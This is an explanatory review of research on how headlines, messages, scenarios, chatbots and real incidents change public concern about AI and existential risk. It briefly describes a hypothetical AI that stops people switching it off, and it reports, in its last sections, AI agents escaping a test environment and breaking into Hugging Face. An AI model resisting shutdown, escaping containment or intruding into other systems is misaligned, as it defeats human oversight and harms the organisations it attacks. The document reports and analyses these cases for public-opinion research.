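Even a believable date might not increase support for policies. Earlier research found that making people feel closer to a risk does not necessarily make them want governments to act on it, and Menon and Zhang's results are consistent with this. One possible reason is that urgency can make a policy look useless. For example, a 50-year-old clerk who expects to lose her job to AI in two years may see little point in a retraining scheme that takes three.

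### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested messages about existential danger in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, all American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

Most participants read five headlines, each with the opening lines of an article. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in how sensational they sounded.

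Participants rated AI's capability to cause each kind of outcome, the likelihood of that outcome within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Reading about existential threats had these effects, compared with reading nothing:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
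| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction in the last column accounts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would look true by chance even if all were false (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

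The headlines made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. A rise of 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 7% of the range, and a rise of 0.31 on a scale from 1 to 10 is about 3%.

It's also hard to know which belief changed, because the capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem. Someone who accepts that AI could kill everyone, but trusts people to prevent it, might choose a high number for "capable" or a low one for "will cause". Hoes and Gilardi noticed after the first experiment that the question could mix up likelihood and impact, so they added the separate ratings.

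These experiments are strongest as a test of the distraction argument, which holds that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI already does. The largest change in the table fits this argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. But the third experiment, which was larger, found a slight rise. Most of the other changes were also upwards, so reading about extinction may have made people a little more wary of AI in general.

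In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. A person can rate every danger as serious, but a government office that investigates one problem has fewer staff for the next. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, therefore treats the effects of such discussion on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

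Strangely, participants on average rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms and of benefits. But the voters in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey rated existential risks as much more damaging than other harms, on a slider that ended at "catastrophic". Perhaps the word "significant" didn't prompt participants to think about the scale of the outcome, so they rated how important the topic sounded.

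### Which message would make people act?

People can become more afraid of something without doing anything about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, wanted to find out how to mobilise the public behind policies that reduce AI's risks. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they looked for messages that would make Americans sign a petition or contact their local representative.

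Researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages at random, and people chose the most and least compelling. Participants saw each message about 3.3 times on average, compared with different messages. A message scored zero if people chose it as most and least compelling equally often.

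Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than extinction.

However, this method can only rank messages against each other. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 30% of readers to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 28%. The extinction message could rank last even though it works nearly as well. It could also rank last if neither message would persuade anybody. To tell these cases apart, the study would have needed to have some people read one message each and others read none, then ask everyone to sign a petition.

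Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message, written in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality. Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero. An unusually good or bad message could have shifted the average for existential risk in the same way, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally made more difference than style.

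The paper's summary overstates the result by calling existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group. It came second to last in some groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The popularity of the jobs theme may also help campaigners less than it seems to. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

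### Why extinction might not move people

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why people don't respond to warnings of extinction: they avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things that relate to their own lives. Some of the evidence is relevant to these explanations, although the message test wasn't designed to check them.

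Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk. Avoiding thoughts of death therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason some people are unconcerned, since it should have made both kinds of message fail. Underestimating exponential growth doesn't look like the main obstacle either. It should make people expect advanced AI too late, but the American public has tended to expect it sooner than experts have.

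Personal relevance fits the results best, since most people have a job or know a child. It also fits Rethink Priorities' suggestion that people can imagine unemployment more easily than the end of humanity. But people also consider harm to jobs and children more likely than extinction, and might sensibly prefer to act on the more likely danger.

Hoes and Gilardi's results are compatible with this message test because the two studies measured different things. Hoes and Gilardi found that people who had read headlines about existential threats perceived more risk than people who hadn't. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which message would make people act, and messages about existential risk came last. A reader could raise her estimate of the chance of extinction from 10% to 12% and still find a message about her daughter's chatbot more compelling.

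The participants in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment also rated existential risks as less likely than present harms, whichever headlines they had read. Campaigners may not have to choose between talking about present harms and talking about extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a narrative that starts with jobs and harm to children and works up to catastrophe.

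### A politician's speech about AI

Researchers have to measure opinions and actions in the same people to see whether a message changes both together. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024.

Participants read either a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician or no statement. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two. Those who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, so they probably read it more carefully than most voters read a speech.

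Battiston and colleagues then asked whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and invited people to write down their arguments. They also offered three petitions on the website Change.org. The changes, in percentage points compared with people who read no statement, were:

| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Argument mentions job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
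| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

The pessimistic version raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene to about 71%, from 64% among those shown no statement. But it made no clear difference to how many were willing to sign a petition. Similarly, Americans can believe there is a risk of extinction from AI without making it a priority when they vote.

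About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The survey's design may explain some of the gap, because the polling company allowed a link to the petitions only at the very end. Still, the gap is a reason to be careful with any test that asks people which message would make them act.

The statements had the most effect on people who had previously leaned the other way. The pessimistic version increased worry about job losses mainly among people who had been optimistic about AI's effect on work. This suggests that some optimists had not reached a considered judgement, since three paragraphs from an invented politician changed what they wrote. But pessimists' worry could not increase as much, because many of them must have been worried about job losses already.

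People's estimates of their own chance of losing their job didn't differ between the groups. Menon and Zhang's texts also had little effect on when people expected automation. In both experiments, people seemed more willing to worry about unemployment in society than to change a specific forecast.

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later. By then, the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene, or in which policies they preferred. If the original groups were about equally likely to return, the second survey would probably have detected a lasting effect of 6.7 points, but could easily have missed one of 3 points. The effect therefore seems to have mostly faded. Donald Trump won the US presidential election and the German government collapsed between the two surveys, which may have helped people forget what they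 had read about robots.

### Does it matter if AI sounds human?

A writer can describe an AI system as something that thinks and decides, or as a set of calculations. Critics of human-like language argue that it misleads people about what AI can do. Such language might also matter for existential risk, because a takeover by something with a mind is easier to picture.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with Americans between January and May 2026. They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems (software that suggests films or products) to make two versions of each. For example, one version mentioned that nobody fully understands "how they think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Each participant read seven or eight pages and answered questions before and after.

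Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data:

Bayes factor = P(data, if there is an effect) ÷ P(data, if there is no effect)

A factor of 10 means the data would be ten times as probable if the effect existed as if it did not, and a factor of 1/10 means the reverse. This method can therefore provide evidence that a text made no difference, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find a difference.

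Among the 718 people who read these packets, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like language on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI, and was inconclusive on the other. For the articles about language models alone, the systems that matter most to the debate about existential risk, the evidence on fear of losing control was inconclusive too. Hou and colleagues also point out that they tested a single reading, while people come across human-like descriptions of AI all the time.

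The articles' subject mattered more. Another 97 people read excerpts from three articles warning of catastrophic risks and major harms to society. Afterwards, they had a worse opinion of AI's overall effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing (about 37). Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size. The readers were no more likely to expect AI to replace human workers, and the result for losing control was inconclusive.

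So even several pages of warnings did not clearly change the belief closest to the argument for existential risk. The loss of confidence in safety testing looks more promising, because someone who doubts that companies can test AI has less reason to judge it safe. But participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading. If the later questions tended to get more doubtful answers, measured confidence would have fallen regardless of the articles. Hou and colleagues could have avoided this problem by comparing these readers with people who read neutral articles, but they looked only at the change within the group. The question about AI's overall effect was the same both times, so that result is more reliable.

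Explaining what AI is may do more than avoiding human-like verbs. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people each read one of five definitions of AI, all about finding patterns in data. Afterwards, 21% said their understanding had changed. Two definitions were particularly good at reducing people's focus on AI as a conscious being, and one of these stated that AI has no awareness like a human's. Because everyone read a definition, some of the improvement in test scores may have come from answering the same questions twice.

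A definition like this could make some people calmer for a bad reason. A few people rejected the CAIS statement by arguing that an AI without feelings would have no motive to take over, and the definition could strengthen that mistaken argument.

### What happens when somebody answers back

Most of these texts presented one case without counterarguments. In real life, people who read a warning about AI soon come across somebody who disagrees with it.

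AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports on an informal 2024 survey in which Americans read short arguments for AI risk. None of the arguments stood out as especially compelling. Their average ratings all fell between 2 and 3, as did the rating for a control argument. The arguments that most raised people's estimates of catastrophe were about ordinary human activity getting out of hand, for example through dangerous tools or very rapid change. Arguments about new AI agents with bad goals ranked lower. This matches Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

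Appealing to expert opinion raised people's estimates the least. Menon and Zhang's texts also relied on expert predictions, which may be another reason they had so little effect. If people doubt that experts can foresee the future of AI, a text that gives an expert's date without any reasoning gives them no other reason to believe the date.

When AI Impacts added counterarguments, the effect reversed. A reader commenting on AI Impacts suggested following each counterargument with a response, and suspected that this might reverse the effect again. If it did, participants were mostly agreeing with whatever they had read last, and a rise in concern after a one-sided text would be poor evidence of what they'd think after hearing both sides. The survey was casual, so this needs a proper experiment, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat small shifts after a headline as changes of mind.

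### Changing two beliefs at once

None of the experiments described so far varied the arrival date of advanced AI separately from its danger. This matters because someone who doubts both that advanced AI will arrive soon and that it is dangerous may need to change both beliefs before becoming worried. Researchers have varied many other features of messages about AI. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested pictures as well as text, and *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) focused on AI's environmental impact.

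Imagine a man called Dan, who shares Ann's doubts about the technology and Ben's confidence that it would be safe. He puts the chance that anyone builds advanced AI at 2%, and the chance of catastrophe if they do at 1.25%. One text could persuade him that advanced AI will probably arrive, and another that it would be dangerous:

| What Dan reads and believes | Someone builds it | Catastrophe, if built | Overall risk |
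|---|---|---|---|
| Neither text | 2% | 1.25% | 0.025% |
| Text about arrival | 80% | 1.25% | 1% |
| Text about danger | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Both texts | 80% | 50% | 40% |

Reading either text alone would leave Dan's estimate at 1%, as low as Ann's and Ben's, but reading both would raise it to 40%. Someone who tested the texts one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was much use.

To find out whether people like Dan are common, researchers could randomly assign participants to the four rows of this table and ask about arrival, danger and concern separately. The study would have to be large. Detecting an extra effect from combining two texts takes about four times as many people as detecting an equally large effect from one text, because the researchers have to compare two differences instead of two averages. They could reduce the number of participants by first asking everyone for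 both probabilities and recruiting only people who gave low answers to each.

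## What do scenarios, demonstrations and real incidents change?

Most of the texts in these experiments described AI's dangers in a few paragraphs and left readers to picture them. If people are calm because they have never pictured advanced AI going wrong, a detailed story, a demonstration or a real incident should worry them more than a summary of the argument.

### How picturing an event changes its probability

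*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine the result of an upcoming US presidential election. Students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than did students who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Some students also had to explain the result they had imagined, but this made no difference to their predictions, so imagining the result seems to have been enough to influence them.

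In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. Perhaps a single dramatic event is easier to picture than a season's record. If so, imagining an AI catastrophe might also make people think it more likely, since it is closer to a single dramatic event.

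None of these students had learned anything new about the candidates or the team. If picturing an AI catastrophe raises people's estimates of the risk in the same way, picturing a century of AI curing diseases should lower them.

Later studies found similar effects on behaviour. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of a 1985 paper) describes an experiment in which homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they later got the chance. But Sherman and colleagues found that when a disease was hard to picture, trying to imagine catching it made people think they were less likely to catch it. People seem to take the difficulty of imagining something as evidence that it probably won't happen.

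The person who told Rethink Priorities that they couldn't see how AI could wipe people out without a body had tried to picture it and got stuck. Just asking them to imagine AI destroying humanity might make them calmer. To worry them, a scenario would have to explain how AI could do it. A scenario in which terrorists use AI to make a virus should also frighten people more easily than one about an AI takeover, because everyone has lived through a pandemic.

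A scenario could also push different readers in opposite directions. Suppose that 60% of readers find one easy to picture and raise their estimate of the risk by 10 percentage points, while the other 40% find it hard and lower theirs by 10:

average change = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2 points

A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the scenario had almost no effect. Asking readers how easily they could picture it would show whether two large effects had cancelled each other out.

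### When more detail makes a danger seem smaller

A writer can make a danger easier to picture by describing several ways it could happen. Earlier research found that listing the causes of an outcome usually makes it seem more likely. *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) found that adding a probability to each cause makes the outcome seem less likely.

In Karmarkar and Kupor's first experiment, 390 people read that everyone had a 58% chance of catching a new infection from a flea bite. One group also read the names of seven kinds of flea that could cause it. Another group read the same names with a probability for each flea, such as 8%, and these added up to 58%. Everyone knew the total, but in this and a dozen further experiments, people judged an outcome less likely when they had seen the smaller numbers. The researchers think people do something closer to averaging the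 probabilities than adding them.

Suppose that a writer thinks AI could cause a catastrophe in four separate ways, each with a 3% chance, for a total of about 12%. Giving all four numbers might leave readers less worried than giving the total, or than describing the four routes without any numbers. (Carlsmith's six claims are different, because they all have to come true. His total really is smaller than the probability of any one claim.)

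Vivid stories have the opposite problem, because each extra detail makes a story easier to picture and less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, the probability of the whole story is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

Readers who find a scenario convincing may overestimate how likely it is. Others may reject the whole danger because one step seems silly, although AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways that the scenario leaves out.

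### Sixteen concerns, briefly and at length

The website Clearer Thinking tested whether more detail makes people more concerned about AI. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems (Travis M., *Study Report*). About half read only a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the rest also read a longer description with examples.

In the description of superintelligence, readers were asked to imagine a billion AIs working together, each more intelligent than any human. The description then explained how an AI told to make as much money as possible might take over the planet's resources and stop anyone who tried to switch it off.

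People who read the full descriptions were only 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, headlines about extinction produced a rise twice as large, 0.28 points on a scale of the same width. With about 200 people in each group, chance can produce differences of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the study could have missed a small real effect. The 0.14 is also an average across all 16 problems, including low-quality AI content and students who cheat, so a large effect on concern about superintelligence would barely change it.

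We can't tell from the experiment whether seeing the list changed anyone's mind, because both groups saw it. Participants rated their general concern about AI at the beginning and end, which could have shown this, but Travis M. doesn't report how their ratings changed.

Travis M. suggests three reasons for the result. People may already have had stable views, since 74% said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI. They may have been too worried already for more information to make much difference. Or concern may depend on values as much as facts, since the extra information had about as little effect as politics or spirituality. The third reason is weak, because finding that information and values both have small effects is not evidence that concern depends on values. Spirituality is also an odd measure of values, since a spiritual person may hold unusual beliefs about what minds are.

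One result from the study suggests that people may find it harder to imagine AI affecting them personally. Before they saw the list, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. Quinnipiac University Poll found a similar gap in views about jobs in March 2026, when 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs but only 30% of employed people were concerned about losing their own. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said people seemed more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out.

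It can be reasonable to worry about AI taking other people's jobs but not your own, because most people would keep theirs even if millions were lost. This makes less sense for extinction, which nobody would survive. Someone who fears AI for society's sake but not for their own is either thinking about smaller dangers or hasn't realized that extinction would kill them too.

### Putting people in the story

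In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to close this gap between society and oneself. They built an AI system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story about how a policy problem would affect them. The system writes an opening, forecasts what would happen to the person, and suggests the next few words whenever they pause.

They tested the system on two subjects, neither of them AI. In the first experiment, 1,007 Americans took part. One group wrote for about six minutes about having to wait 14 months for a medical specialist after cuts to the funding that trains them. A second group read a story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment. The third used the same system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. In the second experiment, with 894 people, the subject was a cyberattack on satellites. The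 table gives the effects of writing the personal story, in standard deviations:

| Compared with | Science funding: feels close | Science funding: supports policy | Satellites: feels close | Satellites: supports policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an expert's story | +0.36 | +0.16 | +0.38 | +0.54 |
| Writing about something else | +0.80 | +0.10 (not clear) | +0.90 | +0.67 |

An effect of 0.36 means that the average writer felt closer to the problem than about 64% of the people who read a story. The system made both problems feel closer by almost the same amount, but changed policy opinions much more on satellites than on science funding. Making a problem feel close evidently doesn't guarantee that people will want to act on it.

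Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected the satellite story to change more opinions because the subject is less politically divisive. They also replaced two policy questions with seven more sensitive ones between the experiments, so some of the difference may come from better measurement. The comparison for science funding isn't quite fair, because the girl's story was about what research achieves, while the participants wrote about what they would lose without it. The two therefore differed in more than whose life they described.

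The effect was largest for people who knew little about the subject, as we would expect if they had never pictured it. Among those unfamiliar with science funding, writing the personal story increased closeness by 0.55 standard deviations and support for funding by 0.32, compared with reading the expert's story. Among those who knew more, closeness rose by only 0.16 and support barely changed. The system seems to have worked mainly by reducing the number of people who felt a problem had nothing to do with them.

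Across more than 23,000 suggestions, the AI mostly supplied concrete details, and the participants supplied feelings and a point of view. Someone who can't picture an AI takeover needs such details, so a system like this might avoid the problem Sherman and his co-authors identified.

But advanced AI may turn out to be more like science funding than like satellites. Most Americans have an opinion about AI, and the subject is becoming more political. In Clearer Thinking's study, people's politics didn't predict how worried they were overall, but in March 2026 a Quinnipiac University poll found that 49% of Democrats were very concerned about AI, compared with 28% of Republicans. A personal story about extinction would also be odd to write, because it ends with the narrator's death, whereas people can imagine how they would cope with a week without satellites. A story about gradually losing control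 to AI might work better, because the narrator is still there to experience it.

### Scenarios, games and films

The best-known AI scenario is probably *AI 2027*, a narrative published in 2025 that follows a fictional AI company month by month. In one ending AI kills everyone, and in the other people keep control. Nobody seems to have published data on whether it changed readers' beliefs. Its popularity doesn't show that it did, since people who choose to read a long scenario about AI probably take the subject seriously already.

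Organisers of tabletop games can measure change more easily, because they have the participants in a room for hours. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and companies competing to develop advanced AI. *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, mentions surveys of participants before and after each game and promises academic publications based on them. But Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), whose paper covers 43 games and almost 200 hours of play, drew their lessons from the people who ran the games. The paper described the evaluation of participants as forthcoming, and its results don't seem to have appeared since.

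Facilitators can notice things a questionnaire would miss, such as which arguments make players go quiet. But they want the game to work, and they may remember shaken players better than bored ones. Most players also knew something about AI beforehand, so even a large measured change among them would be weak evidence about people who have never thought about it.

Governments use similar exercises to prepare for a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members dealing with a simulated AI crisis. The sessions were meant to help them engage with the practical problems, which they could do without changing their minds about how likely such a crisis was.

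In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe an exercise by the research organisation RAND about a large cyberattack that might be the work of a rogue AI agent. Many participants said that current defences couldn't cope, and that it might be almost impossible to respond effectively if the attacker really was an AI. Their answers don't necessarily show that they had become worried, because they were asked what would happen *if* the attack came. They were raising their estimate of the chance that people would fail to stop a dangerous AI, which Ben, in the earlier example, is calm because he thinks is low. They could still think that such an attack will never happen. The organisers had also written a scenario in which the AI had already spread widely, which made failure likely from the start.

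A scenario can even be reassuring. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* recruited 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of the rationalist forum LessWrong. About half first imagined being the US president and hearing that China had made a breakthrough in AI. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. The people who had imagined the crisis may have expected more cooperation, but this is weak evidence, because with about 21 people in each group, chance could produce a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Still, someone who spends several minutes working out how to deal with a crisis has pictured people dealing with it, and Carroll's experiments suggest that this should make success seem more likely.

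Films reach far more people than games do, and the many mentions of *Terminator* in surveys and interviews show that people use images from films when they talk about AI. But people choose their films, and someone who already fears machines may enjoy being frightened by them, so comparing viewers with non-viewers would not show what a film changed. Films may also make a robot uprising both easier to picture and easier to dismiss as fiction, and these effects would partly cancel out. A few of the people who rejected the CAIS statement in 2023 gave science fiction as their reason.

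### Ten minutes with a chatbot

People can also see for themselves what AI can do. In June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, after randomly assigning about half of them to talk to ChatGPT, Replika or Anima for at least ten minutes. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes this design but doesn't say what difference the conversations made. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and those more familiar with technology tended to view AI more favourably.

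Whatever effect the conversations had, they would be a poor test of how people react to advanced AI. Ten minutes with a chatbot could persuade someone like Ann that the technology is real, but it could also reassure her that it is friendly, particularly if she got Replika or Anima, which are designed to be companions. If she came to expect advanced AI sooner but feared it less, she could end up as worried as before. Her answers to Guingrich and Graziano's statements about how bad AI is, and whether it will take over, would reflect the combined effect without showing how each belief had changed.

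A better demonstration would show an AI doing something its developers had tried to prevent. This would test whether people think AI is safe because they have never seen it misbehave. Another group could watch an equally impressive but harmless demonstration, such as an AI writing a large program, to separate the effect of seeing misbehaviour from the effect of seeing what AI can do.

Americans have meanwhile been seeing what AI can do by using it themselves, outside any controlled experiment. The share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll, and 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, while 8% said slower. Americans also became more pessimistic about AI over the same months. But so much else happened that year that we can't tell whether using AI made people more negative about it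 or they became more negative despite using it.

### Did the events of 2026 change public opinion?

In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The public warnings from inside AI companies followed in September. If real events worry people more than arguments do, concern should be higher in polls taken after September than in polls taken before July.

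In the trend figures of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in less than a year. It then stopped rising:

| AI will do | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

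So the large change came before the break-in, and there is no sign of another after it. Part of the earlier rise came from undecided people forming an opinion. Among those who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose by 8 points rather than 11, from 54% to 62%. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, so worries about work probably explain some of the rise too.

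A single poll has a margin of error, and the difference between two polls has a larger one. The March poll interviewed 1,397 adults and had a margin of 3.3 points. If the September margin was about the same, the margin for the change is:

√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points

The true change from March to September could therefore be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. A modest increase in pessimism after the break-in could easily have gone unnoticed.

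The question is also about daily life. Someone could hear about the break-in, become much more afraid of losing control of AI, and still say that AI does her more good than harm because it helps her write emails. Answers about human survival would be a better comparison, but the March release has no question on that. It reports that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI in general, while the 73% in September were concerned about human survival, so the lower September figure doesn't show that people had calmed down.

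On YouGov's question about AI ending humanity, liberals became much more worried between 2023 and September 2026, while conservatives did not. But the rise could have come at any time in those three years. The same incidents were in the news for conservatives, so if the incidents caused the rise, something must have made liberals much more responsive to them.

### Why polls can't isolate one event

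A national poll can only register an event that people have heard about:

change in the national figure = share who have heard × change among those who have heard

Suppose a quarter of Americans had heard about the break-in by September, and the news turned one in ten of them from unconcerned to concerned. The share of the public that is concerned would rise by 2.5 points, which is too small a change for these polls to detect. The incident could therefore have persuaded many people without affecting the poll results noticeably.

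Large changes are also hard to interpret, because an event that gets a lot of attention brings expert interviews, statements from politicians and arguments on social media, and a poll taken afterwards measures the combined effect of the event and the reaction to it. People can take different things from the same incident. One person may hear mainly that an AI broke into another company, and another that people found out and dealt with it.

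Other AI news also makes it hard to isolate the effect of a single incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey that opened on 30 April 2026, just after news about Claude Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, and closed just before the break-in. The organisers warn readers to keep these dates in mind. The responses make a useful baseline, but surveying the same people again in October would have measured the combined effects of the break-in, the September warnings and everything else since the spring, including the start of the midterm election campaign.

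If an event happens while a survey is under way, pollsters can compare people who answered in the two days before it with people who answered in the two days after, when little else has changed. This requires lucky timing and only shows the immediate effect. Battiston and colleagues found that the effect of a political speech about AI had mostly faded after a couple of months, and the effect of news stories may fade as quickly.

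### What happened when people heard about the break-in

Focus groups can show in more detail how people react to an incident, but not how common the reaction is. The message-testing firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups to find a persuasive case for regulating AI. It held them with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message.

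In the first round, the case for taking catastrophic risks seriously rested on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the break-in, and reports that this had a sizeable effect. People who might have dismissed future dangers as speculation now found them plausible, and many were horrified.

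Weeks after the break-in, most of the participants still hadn't heard of it, so they hadn't weighed it and decided that it didn't matter. That would help explain why national polls hardly moved. It also suggests that some of them had been calm because they lacked information, or because the danger seemed like fiction until they had a real example.

The account prompted people to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. They had known these images for years, so they had lacked only a reason to connect them with real machines. However, the second script also mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, which would have reminded people of those films anyway.

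That was one of several changes to the script. Engagious also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that AI is dehumanising, which participants received much better. Liking the earlier parts more may have made people readier to believe the part about catastrophe. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants, and focus groups are usually small, so a few talkative people could account for much of the difference between rounds. The firm also wanted to find a message that works, and it had rewritten this one after the first version failed.

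The participants' views on policy changed less than their views on danger. In the first round, people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so they didn't need to picture a disaster to want a way to switch off AI in a crisis. Many unconcerned Americans likewise told pollsters that they wanted guardrails. After hearing about both present and future dangers, conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly, and some liberals doubted that companies would obey it.

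A randomised version of this test would be easy to run while many people still don't know about the break-in. Researchers could tell one group what happened, give another the same argument about losing control without a real example, and tell a third nothing. They would then know whether the incident itself changed people's views.

### Which belief should an incident change?

A real incident is evidence, unlike an invented scenario. Someone who thought that AI only does what its programmers tell it to should change their mind when AI agents break into another company's systems. How much this should change their estimate of the overall risk depends on what else they believe.

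Ben puts the chance that somebody builds advanced AI at 80%, the chance that it then does something dangerous at 25%, and the chance that people fail to stop it at 5%. Suppose that the break-in convinces him that advanced AI will certainly do something dangerous:

before: 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 1%

after: 0.8 × 1 × 0.05 = 4%

His estimate has risen fourfold, but he still thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, because he trusts people to stop it. If he also sees the break-in as proof that people notice such incidents in time, he might lower his 5% to 2.5%, which would make his overall estimate 2%. Somebody else could conclude that the developers failed to contain even today's AI, and raise the 5% instead.

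The incident could affect Dan much more, since he doubts both that advanced AI is coming and that it would be dangerous. A break-in by AI agents shows both ability and disobedience, so it might change both of the beliefs that keep him calm. If he ended up with the same numbers as Ben after the break-in, his estimate would rise 160-fold, from 0.025% to 4%, but he would still tell a pollster that AI was unlikely to cause human extinction.
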